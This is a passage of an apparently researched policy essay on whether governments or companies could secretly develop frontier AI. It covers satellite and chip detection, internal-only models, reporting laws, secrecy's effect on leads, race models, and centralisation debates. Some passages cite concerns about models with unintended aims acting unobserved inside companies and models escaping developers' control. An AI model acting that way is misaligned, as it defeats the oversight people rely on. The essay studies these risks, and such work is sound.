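| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, which are odd on so small a building |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large halls, substations and rows of generators |

Some researchers conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 MW if nobody is trying to hide them. The Federation of American Scientists, however, thinks it may not be feasible to find even very large ones without already knowing where to look.

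The federation's caution seems better justified. The 10 MW figure comes from a single test, in which image-recognition software identified every data centre above that size in its sample and missed the four below it. Recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than searching a country for one. If software wrongly flagged 1 percent of ordinary industrial buildings, it would raise 10,000 false alarms in a country with a million of them. Satellite pictures are therefore most useful for checking a tip. Intelligence agencies have better cameras than the public, and heat-sensing satellites may help, including a commercial one launched in March 2026 that can pick out details 3.5 metres across.

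A state can make the search even harder by hiding computers underground, in an existing factory or among the servers of an ordinary data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though they thought a site of the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

A firm would find it hard to hide a data centre because it needs planning permission and its neighbours may object to the noise. In spring 2025, aerial photographs taken for environmental campaigners showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre, although the company had permits for only 15. A state could have prevented the flight by closing the airspace.

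### Researchers

Flerov inferred that the United States was working on an atomic bomb because American physicists had stopped publishing, but a similar halt would be weaker evidence of a secret AI project. Leading AI companies already publish little of their best work, so a researcher who stops writing papers may have joined one of them. China's travel restrictions would also help hide a project there, because its staff would not be the only AI specialists missing from foreign conferences.

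Even so, an intelligence agency could manage to watch the people who matter. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of researchers are important to frontier AI. An agency could look for groups of them changing jobs or moving to the same town, and interview their former colleagues. A state can hide some of these moves by recruiting people before they become well known. A firm has less control because its staff can resign and tell friends why.

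One unhappy employee can also expose a secret project. Scher proposes rewards for people who report such projects and asylum for them and their families. He points to the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) expect that checks on people could still work if a developer spread its training over many small sites, because a very large network would need many accomplices.

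An advanced AI project may become easier to hide if AI systems take over most AI research. A project that needs 50 people has fewer potential informants than one that needs 2,000. It also takes fewer researchers away from conferences, where their absence could be noticed.

### Money

A private firm that wants to spend billions of dollars has to persuade investors or lenders, who will ask what the money is for. The firm can avoid describing the model to them, but it can hardly hide the data centre. A state can put the cost in a secret budget that only a few legislators see.

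Secret budgets leak as well. OECD's *US Approves $9 Billion for AI Chips Amid National Security Concerns* (2026) describes a secret package to buy AI chips and equipment for American intelligence agencies, including the NSA and the CIA. It is an AI-generated summary of news coverage, so it is weak evidence about the details. If it is right, the size of the programme became public almost as soon as the government approved it. Assuming $50,000 for each chip and its share of the building, $9 billion would pay for about 180,000 chips, nearly as many as Colossus can hold.

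### How large a secret project could be, and for how long

The AI Futures Project, a research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Under its plan, the United States and China would jointly audit chip makers and use customer records to trace the buyers. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the group expects this to find 98.5 percent of existing chips. At that rate, governments would miss about 300,000 chips, based on Epoch's total of 20.2 million.

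No government has that kind of access to its rivals today, so a hidden project could now be larger. The group's follow-up, *Additional research for Plan A*, says members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

A secret project could also divide its chips. Scher and Thiergart describe 20 sites with 5,000 chips each that train one model together. They think a determined state would pay for this even if it cost 30 percent more than a single site. This is one reason they would rather track chips from the factory than search for data centres. Another is that fewer than 20 factories make the necessary chips, while most data centres have nothing to do with AI.

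These studies estimate how much a developer could hide, but not for how many years, which would depend mostly on what intelligence agencies can do. For example, a project with a 20 percent chance of discovery each year has about an even chance of staying hidden for three years. At 5 percent a year, it has an even chance of staying hidden for more than 13. Historical cases also vary widely. Soviet spies learned of the American bomb programme within months of Roosevelt's approval, while Biopreparat stayed mostly hidden for about 16 years.

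Detection gets harder over time because better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a project needs. Those algorithms also help developers who work openly with far more chips. A small hidden project is therefore better suited to breaking an agreement that others obey than to overtaking companies that are racing ahead.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think countries can probably see a lot of each other's AI work because frontier training needs so many chips, but they warn that this could change. Inspections would make a project harder to hide. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that if governments made a serious effort, they could be able to check how data centres develop and run AI within a few years. Scher and Thiergart are also hopeful, but say that most of the methods they studied still need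 years of development. Governments may still refuse inspections, because an inspector who can confirm what a data centre is doing may learn other secrets there. This problem is drawn from the history of arms control in War on the Rocks.

### Models that stay inside the company

None of these signs shows how capable a model is. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The same model was behind OpenAI's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI warned that results without computer-checked proofs could contain errors. Still, outsiders learned roughly what the model could do only because OpenAI chose to show them.

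A gap between finishing a model and releasing it is normal. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. For about seven months, its staff and a few outside testers could use a model much better than anything the public had seen.

Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, explained why this gap could become dangerous in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). A company could use its best model to do the research for a better one, then repeat the process with the new model. If each round took less time, the company's private models could move far ahead of its public ones before anyone outside noticed. Apollo worried that a company could gain enormous power this way without any democratic check. It also worried that a model with unintended aims would have access to the company's code and computers while only the company was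 watching.

Companies have reasons to hold a model back. Competitors can't distill a model they can't use, and chips that serve customers aren't available for research. But a company that holds back its best model gives up sales that would help pay for its data centres. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a forum post that takes the danger seriously, lists other obstacles. A company might need customer usage to train powerful models, foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out, and leaks become more likely as the stakes rise and more people know.

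The last two objections are the strongest. If all of a company's engineers use a new model, thousands of people know how good it is, and any of them could easily tell someone that it now does their job. The company could restrict the model to a small team, but it would then get less research out of it. A large company could probably keep such a secret for months, which may be enough if progress is fast, but it would be surprising if the secret lasted for years.

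### What companies must report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is unusual in covering models that a company uses only internally. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. They must also send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

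The public cannot demand to see those summaries. A developer has to publish a report on a model only when it makes that model available to outsiders. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as dangers such as help with biological weapons, serious cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control. A company with a model that is very good at AI research would have to consider these dangers, but it would not have to announce the model's research ability.

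California's SB 53 gives a company 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours and otherwise follows much of California's approach.

European rules apply earlier in a model's development. Under the EU's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has used, or will use, more than 10^25 calculations in training. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to meet the Act's safety duties. Companies that sign it promise to give the EU's AI Office a safety report by the time they release a model, and to report a theft of its weights within five days. But the Act mainly governs models that companies put on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a US company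 uses only internally. It also exempts military and national security uses.

These laws make it riskier for a company to hide a dangerous model, partly because SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers. But they depend on companies to report themselves, so they do little to help governments find a project that a company has decided to conceal altogether. They help even less in finding a project hidden by another government.

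### Three kinds of secret project

| Sign | State project | Firm acting alone | Firm whose work the state classifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Makers know, but the state can order silence or use contractors | Makers and cloud providers know | Makers know the total, but not how much goes to secret work |
| Electricity | The state can use its own supply | The utility knows and may publish plans | Secret work can share the firm's normal supply |
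| Buildings | A closed site, still visible to satellites | Planning files, neighbours and satellites | Existing data centres provide cover |
| Researchers | Many must leave their jobs to join | Staff can quit and talk | Most can stay with the same employer |
| Money | A secret budget | Investors, lenders and public filings | The firm's ordinary income hides part of the cost |
| Capability | No customers to satisfy | Staff, products and legal reports give hints | Staff risk prison for talking, and officials can restrict reports |

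A private firm acting alone has the hardest time hiding a large project, though it may hide a model for months. A state that starts from nothing has better legal tools, but rivals can notice it gathering the chips and researchers it needs.

The easiest project to hide would probably be one inside a company that already has the buildings and staff. If the American government classified part of OpenAI's or Google's research, the buildings would look the same from above and most of the staff would arrive at the same offices. IBM kept a secret for the NSA for 16 years under a similar arrangement, though with a much smaller group. The main risk of exposure would come at the start, when investigators began asking about employees and people who could not get clearance moved to other work. Any foreign spy already inside the company would also notice these changes.

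### What is publicly known about state projects

There is no public evidence that the United States or China runs its own secret project to train frontier models. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people (The Washington Times, 2025). The federal government has since started the Genesis Mission, which gives scientists AI tools and the use of the national laboratories' computers, but it announced the mission publicly and works with private companies on it.

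The report of the $9 billion package is mild evidence against a secret American model. It describes intelligence agencies as so short of chips that they depend on Anthropic's models. They would be unlikely to do that if they had a better model of their own, though a different agency could still have one.

Michael Kuiken, a member of the same commission, said of China in May 2025, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain". He presented this as a sensible assumption and gave no evidence of a hidden model. China has at least kept related work quiet. OODA Loop's *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West* repeats a Reuters report that former ASML engineers at a laboratory in Shenzhen built a prototype machine for making advanced chips. They finished it early in 2025, and it filled nearly a whole factory floor, but Reuters did not reveal it until December. Nobody has said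 when American intelligence found out. The shortage of Huawei chips that DeepSeek's founder complained about could mean that China has none to spare for a secret project, or that such a project is using some of them.

This silence is strong evidence against a secret project only if we would probably have heard of one that existed. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a state has a secret project with a million chips, and a 90 percent chance that the public would have heard of it by now if it existed. Hearing nothing should lower the first estimate to about 1 percent. The public might have only a 20 percent chance of noticing a project with 10,000 chips, in which case hearing nothing would lower the estimate only to about 8 percent. Intelligence agencies can make the same calculation with better information, but an agency that had found a rival's project would have good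 reason to keep quiet about it.

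## How secrecy affects who develops advanced AI first

A developer can hide its best model for months, but the size of its lead depends on how soon rivals can build something as good. Researchers have measured such leads for released models.

### Measured leads

The usual method is to compare closed models, whose developers keep the weights secret, with open models, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, the best open model was on average four months behind the best closed one from 1 January to 28 May 2026. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

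The method favors the open models. For each day, Epoch took the best open model and looked for the most recent date on which no closed model beat it in more than 95 percent of simulated repeats of the data. When Epoch compared only its best estimates of the scores, the gap grew to six months. For example, Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months older, scored 153.5, but both scores are so uncertain that the order could be wrong.

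The average gap was 8 points. OpenAI took more than eight months to improve by about that much, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, so four months is probably a low estimate.

Epoch gives two more reasons to think the real gap between open and closed models is larger than the measured one. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Closed companies also don't always release their best models. If a closed company keeps a model for three months before releasing it, and an open developer releases at once, a measured gap of four months is really seven.

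The lead of closed models over open ones also depends on the skill being tested. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on hacking tasks in mid-2026. It matched a closed model from four months earlier on short tasks and one from seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the best closed American models. By October, Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, which was six to seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) warns that a single number doesn't show which abilities the open models have matched and which they haven't.

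The leading closed companies are much closer to each other. In Epoch's May data, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored 159.4, 156.6 and 156.2, and the margins of error were larger than the differences. All three keep their weights and best methods secret, but none had a long lead over the other two, at least in released models.

The gap between open and closed models doesn't measure the effect of secrecy alone, because closed companies also have more chips and money, and some open developers narrow the gap through distillation. We need a calculation to separate the effect of secrecy from that of computing power.

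### What a year of secrecy is worth

Better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a gain of about threefold a year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the compute used to train frontier models grew about fivefold a year, but they don't say over which period. Multiplying the two rates gives growth of about fifteenfold a year in effective compute, which is the compute that training would have needed with older methods.

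Suppose a follower has one eighth of the leader's compute and learns each of the leader's algorithmic insights *d* years late. Its effective compute is then smaller than the leader's by a factor of 8 × 3^*d*. The leader was at that level some time ago, and because its effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, we can work out when:

Lag in years = (ln 8 + *d* × ln 3) / ln 15

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If the follower learns every insight immediately, *d* is 0 and the lag is about nine months, all of it due to having fewer chips. If every insight stays secret for a year, *d* is 1 and the lag is about 14 months, or about five months longer. Keeping each insight secret for three months adds about five weeks.

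Keeping methods secret for a year gives a developer less than a year's lead, because a follower can still use its chips to improve its models while its methods are out of date. The exact lead depends on the growth rates.

| Growth each year | Lag from having one eighth of the compute | Extra lag from a year of secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Compute 5-fold, algorithms 3-fold | 9 months | 5 months |
| Compute 2-fold, algorithms 3-fold | 14 months | 7 months |
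| Compute 5-fold, algorithms 10-fold | 6 months | 7 months |

Secrecy matters more if companies run short of money or electricity for new chips, because better methods then account for more of the progress. It also matters more if AI systems speed up the discovery of new methods. If compute stopped growing altogether, keeping methods secret for a year would give a developer a full year's lead.

The formula is too simple to predict real leads. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much compute to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored almost as high, 148.2 against 150. If methods become three times as efficient each year, they would have improved only about 1.7-fold in that time. Unless the compute estimate is badly wrong, Moonshot must have made up the rest of the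 difference some other way, perhaps by finding better methods of its own, distilling other companies' models or tuning its model to the public tests.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the similar example of DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models matched leading American models on several tests with roughly a tenth of the compute, at least partly because of better algorithms. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on V3's final training run, but that figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and analysts put the company's total spending on servers at around $1.6 billion. A follower can evidently train a single model with much less compute than the leader, but it still needs many chips for the research that makes this possible.

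These cases suggest that the formula overstates how much a shortage of chips holds back a good follower. Secrecy may still have delayed Moonshot and DeepSeek, but nobody knows how much sooner they would have caught up if OpenAI had published its methods.

### Stolen weights

A follower that steals the weights of the leader's newest model gets the whole result of the leader's compute and algorithms at once, which it would not get by stealing methods. Its lag falls to zero on the day of the theft, then grows by a month every month while the leader trains better models and the follower still has the old one.

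If a follower whose own models are 14 months behind steals the leader's latest model, the stolen model stays ahead of the follower's own for about 14 months. A follower that steals the latest model every six months is never more than six months behind, however well the leader protects its methods. So a developer that guards its research very well but its model weights poorly may have hardly any lead over a capable intelligence service.

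Even then, the thief has fewer chips. With one eighth of the leader's compute, it can run about one eighth as many copies of the model at the same speed. This matters little for a few cyberattacks but a lot if the leader is using hundreds of thousands of copies for research. The thief can also use its copies for research, which would shorten its lag in building the next model.

A single theft of methods has a smaller, temporary effect. If the follower was a year behind on methods and learns everything today, it gains about five months once it has trained a new model. If it then learns nothing more for a year, it is a year behind on methods again. A spy who keeps reporting therefore helps the follower much more than one stolen archive, at least for methods.

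### When followers make their own discoveries

The calculation so far assumes that the follower learns only from the leader. In practice, the follower also does its own research and may reinvent a secret before it leaks.

Suppose secrets leak after an average of two years and rivals reinvent them after an average of one year, with the chance of each staying constant over time. The follower gets the insight from whichever happens first, after an average of 1 / (1/2 + 1/1) years, or eight months. Now suppose the leader moves the work to a government laboratory and doubles the average time before a leak to four years. The follower's average wait rises only to about ten months, because it usually reinvents the insight before a leak occurs.

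If reinvention takes ten years on average, the same improvement in security delays the follower by about 14 months and lengthens the lead by almost six. This dependence on reinvention time is the main reason we can't convert a record of keeping secrets into a number of months. Secrecy helps most with discoveries that hardly anyone else is close to making, such as the TEA laser. Many AI insights are probably closer to the one-year case, because several well-funded companies are looking for ways to improve language models.

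Followers also discover things the leader doesn't know. If every developer keeps its discoveries secret, the leader misses what followers find, and developers waste time on problems that others have already solved. Secrecy can therefore extend the leader's lead while also slowing the leader down. The leader may accept this in a race, and people who want AI to develop more slowly might welcome the slowdown.

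### Racing to the Precipice

The size of a lead matters partly because it affects how much care developers can take without falling behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) studies this with a mathematical model of teams racing to build the first powerful AI.

The model assigns each team a random ability between zero and some maximum. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows the team down, so its score is its ability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winning team's safety level. A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team would hate to see that rival win.

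Suppose two bitter rivals, with *e* equal to 1, have abilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and both know it. The weaker team can score 0.6 by ignoring safety, so the stronger team can choose a safety level of only 0.3 if it wants to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If the weaker team's ability were 0.8, the stronger team could choose only 0.1, and the chance would be 90 percent. If enmity falls to *e* = 0.5 with the original abilities, the stronger team can choose a safety level of 0.6, because the weaker team would rather lose to a fairly careful rival than win recklessly.

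Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's most surprising conclusion was that information makes the race more dangerous. Solving the model for two bitter rivals gives these average chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | Maximum ability 1 | Maximum ability 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own ability | 67% | 8% |
| Both teams' abilities | 67% | 23% |

Real developers know roughly how good their own models are, so secrecy between them corresponds to the middle row. When the maximum ability is 4, differences in ability are usually large compared with how much precautions slow a team down. A strong team that can't see its rival assumes it is well ahead and takes every precaution, but it would cut back on safety if it could see that the rival was close. Secrecy lowers the danger in that case from 23 to 8 percent. When the maximum ability is only 1,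 both teams expect a close race whatever they know, so secrecy doesn't change the average danger.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later studied a more flexible model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, in which a small lead makes victory more likely but doesn't guarantee it. They found that learning a rival's ability can make teams more careful if they discover they are far apart, because they have less reason to compete, but teams that discover they are close may race harder and neglect safety. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead has a large effect on who wins.

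Both models are limited as guides to this question. The teams can't steal from each other, so secrecy affects only what they believe, not how fast they work. Safety always slows a team down in the models, but in reality a company may sell more of an AI system that customers trust. No team in either model races against an imaginary rival, as the Americans partly did when they feared a German bomb.

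How publishing proof of a lead affects the race depends on the size of the lead. A developer could calm the race by proving that it is two years ahead, but might intensify it by proving a lead of only four months. Measured leads are closer to four months.

### One project or several

Some proposals would lengthen the lead by combining American developers into one project. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Davidson and Hadshar take centralising to mean either merging all the projects or closing every one except the leader's. They say it is very unclear whether this would be good, but their best guess is that it would be bad, mainly because it would concentrate power.

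A merger of three equal companies would give one project three times the compute each had alone, which by the same formula is worth about five months of progress. But bureaucracy and a lack of competition could slow the merged project's research. If its methods improved only half as fast as before, it would lose about 2.4 months a year, cancelling the gain in about two years.

Davidson and Hadshar also expect China to respond. Chinese leaders would see a large American project as a sign that the United States considered AGI decisive, and they might combine their own companies or try harder to steal the weights. At worst, the project would shrink the American lead it was meant to extend.

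They give security arguments both for and against a single project. It would have fewer systems to defend, more money, and better access to government protection. But it might attract stronger and earlier attacks, before its defences were ready. It might also have more staff who could leak than the companies it replaced. In reply to a reader, they say that three laboratories with 100 staff each have 300 potential leakers, while a national project might hire 1,000 people.

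One reader of the post on LessWrong objected that several projects give a thief several chances. If a hacker has a 50 percent chance against a single project, and an independent 50 percent chance against each of three companies, the chance of stealing at least one company's model is about 88 percent. Splitting the attackers' effort might reduce each chance to 33 percent, but the chance of stealing at least one model would still be about 70 percent. Three companies are as safe as the single project only if the chance of breaking into each is below about 21 percent.

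This objection is good if the companies' models are about equally capable, since the thief needs only one of them. It is weaker if one company is well ahead, because stealing from the others would gain the thief less. The companies' chances of being robbed may also not be independent. If they all use the same chips and the same government advice, a single flaw could expose them all, and dividing the work among companies would then make less difference, whether it helps or hurts secrecy.

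Davidson and Hadshar argued that the companies don't have to be as secure as a single project, only secure enough. According to one reply, the American government could probably bring between two and five projects up to SL4, and perhaps SL5. That seems optimistic, given how uncertain it is whether even one project can reach SL5.

Another reader objected that the post compared an advanced single project with several less advanced companies, when people would try harder to steal a better model whoever owned it. At the same level of capability, this reader argued, the incentive to steal is the same, so the single project should be safer from theft because its security is better. The authors accepted part of this, but still thought that centralising would itself persuade China that AGI mattered. The reader found that plausible but preferred the word "motivation" to "incentive", because the argument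 didn't appeal to China's rational self-interest.

The commenters also disagreed about how a single project would affect the speed of progress. One thought it would slow progress enormously, and blamed fusion power's slow development on governments putting most of their money into one type of reactor, the tokamak. Another replied that fusion had to wait for better magnets and electronics, so the difficulty may have led to centralisation rather than the reverse. The Manhattan Project is also a poor comparison, because few people were working on a bomb before it began, whereas merging existing AI companies would interrupt projects that are already moving quickly.

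Davidson and Hadshar suggest a compromise in which one project does only the most expensive training and safety testing, and many companies adapt and sell its models. This would keep some competition, but each company given the models would be another place to steal them from.

### Aschenbrenner's case for a state-led project

The best-known argument for state leadership comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the OpenAI memo about how easily China could study the company's work. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), published after he left OpenAI, he predicted that the American government would start some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought no start-up could handle superintelligence.

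Much of his case rests on secrecy. He argued that the companies' weak security was in effect handing their research to China, and that only the government could protect the model weights and methods against a determined state. In his view, a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the most dangerous stage to make its systems safe, which it couldn't do if China had stolen the same technology. He also thought that an established chain of command should control a weapon-like technology, rather than the heads of a few companies.

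The lead calculation supports part of his argument. If weights were stolen often, there would be almost no time for safety work, whatever advantage the United States had in chips. But protecting methods would gain less time than he suggests if rivals can rediscover them, and it is also the protection that would slow American research most. A government could get much of the benefit he wants by requiring very strong security for weights at several private companies, without running a project itself.

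His proposal is closer to this than the phrase "government project" suggests. He imagined that companies, cloud providers and the government might work together under something like defence contracts, with researchers still formally employed by firms. This would be private work under state secrecy rules, so its security would depend on how carefully the government supervised its contractors. The cases of Snowden, Williams and the Dutch centrifuge firm show how badly such supervision can fail.

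Aschenbrenner also assumes that the government would use its lead for safety. Forethought doubts this, because a government that had justified a project by the need to beat China might find it politically hard to pause, even with a large lead.

### Bostrom's case for private development under government

Bostrom (2025) proposes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that development be left to companies that investors around the world can own. The host government would set safety rules and could block dangerous products and vet technical staff to stop spies. But it would promise not to nationalise the companies or tax away their profits. He takes no position on whether there should be one such company or several.

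He compares this with the American defence industry. Lockheed Martin and Boeing have private shareholders, but the government controls much of what they do through clearances, export rules, its power as the main customer, and officials who work inside their plants. The government can also force them to put its orders first. The example supports his claim that a government doesn't need to own a company to protect its secrets.

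Bostrom mainly argues that if foreign governments and their wealthiest citizens owned shares in the leading company, they would profit from its success and have less reason to sabotage it or rush to beat it. He suggests limiting any single country's stake to something like 20 percent. He expects foreign ownership to make competing projects somewhat less urgent for America's rivals, but he doesn't expect them to give up those projects now.

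Bostrom's proposal gives up some secrecy. A company that sells shares to the public has to disclose more, which he lists as one reason leading AI companies have stayed private. He would also spread data centres across several countries, and perhaps keep model weights abroad, to make seizure by the American government harder. Each extra site gives foreign intelligence services another target, and some sites would be on foreign territory. He partly recognises this conflict, since he would disperse the data centres only as far as security allows.

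A country that owns shares in an AI company also has a reason to steal from it. A 20 percent stake entitles the country to a share of the profits but not to the model's weights, which it may want for its army. So Bostrom's plan might reduce the desire to race without reducing spying very much. But the plan would still work tolerably well if secrets leaked, whereas a national project designed to keep a monopoly would fail if someone stole its model.

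Bostrom also argues that a secret state project would be hard to oversee. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman learned of it only after he became president. If an American project excluded foreigners, about 96 percent of the world's people would have no say in it, and Bostrom doubts that ordinary Americans would be guaranteed a say either.

### Kokotajlo's objections to secrecy

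Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, objects to secret AI development by both companies and governments. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he argued that secrecy would make people more likely to lose control of AI and a small group more likely to gain too much power.

His argument about safety is that secrecy leaves fewer people to find mistakes. If a project hides its best models, only the few safety researchers it has cleared can study them. They will have little time, may share the same blind spots, and may hesitate to contradict their managers. Thousands of outside experts can't help because they don't know what the models are doing. GCHQ's cryptographers missed important uses of their own discovery for similar reasons, and missing a danger in an AI model could be much worse.

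On power, he argues that outsiders can't object to something they don't know about. A company's leaders or a few officials could decide what goals to give a very capable system, and legislators, courts and the public might not learn of the decision until it was too late to change it.

The concern that openness would help rivals who care less about safety is a much better reason to hide methods and weights than to hide what a model can do. A developer could publish test results, descriptions of dangerous behaviour and its safety plans while keeping its training methods secret. Outside researchers could then check some of its claims, and companies could share safety techniques that don't make models more capable.

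Even if the training method stayed secret, announcing that a model can do most AI research would tell rivals that this is possible, just as spies' reports encouraged Soviet physicists to look again at natural uranium. In a close race, it could also persuade rivals to take more risks, as the race models suggest. But test results help a rival much less than a training method does, and they give everybody else some warning. Companies already publish test results for the models they sell, so doing the same for models they use only internally would be a modest change.

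### Would better secrecy make a state first?

Even if governments keep technological secrets better than companies, a government won't necessarily develop advanced AI first. Secrecy slows competitors that are behind, so it helps a developer most when that developer is already ahead.

Companies are ahead now, as far as anyone outside government knows. They employ most of the leading researchers and own most of the chips that Epoch could trace. The reported $9 billion American package would pay for about 180,000 chips, less than 1 percent of the world's frontier AI chips. If a leading company used 2 million chips for its own work, a state project with 180,000 would be almost 11 months behind by the earlier formula, even if it knew all of the company's methods and kept its own perfectly secret.

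The state has one advantage when it is behind. It can demand information from companies or hire their staff under contract, while the companies may learn nothing about its own discoveries. With enough chips, it could combine its secret methods with everything the companies know and overtake them. But it would need to buy millions of chips, which would be hard to conceal.

Better secrecy may add little to a government's chance of developing advanced AI first, as an example with made-up probabilities illustrates. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that a government starts a serious project of its own in time, a 25 percent chance that such a project gets enough chips and researchers to compete, and a 50 percent chance that it then finishes first. The government's overall chance of finishing first is the product of these, 5 percent. If excellent secrecy raises the 50 percent to 60, the overall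 chance rises only to 6 percent. Secrecy might also slightly improve the project's chance of getting enough chips and researchers, by delaying the moment when rivals notice and respond, but the overall chance would still depend mainly on politics and money.

A government could become first more easily by taking over the leading company or classifying its work. The same researchers would then finish the same project on the same computers, but under government authority. Whether this happens depends on emergency powers, elections and how frightened officials become, and a history of leaks is little help in predicting any of these. That history would matter afterwards, when the government tried to stop rivals from catching up.

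China's government can direct private companies more easily than the American government can, but Chinese companies have less computing power than American ones. Keeping Chinese methods secret wouldn't give DeepSeek the chips it lacks. Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, have also published the weights of strong models, which they wouldn't do if they mainly wanted a secret lead. This could change if one of them overtook the American companies and the government decided to keep that company's next model private.

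A developer could still build advanced AI before its rivals and hide it from them for a while. A leading company could probably do this for a few months, since its lead over the nearest competitor may be about that long and it can keep a model secret for a similar time. By then, either its staff would have talked or a competitor would have built something as good. At today's pace, a few months is roughly one new generation of models. If AI systems do most of the research and progress becomes ten times faster, the same few months would bring several years of progress at today's pace, and rivals might find out too late to catch up.
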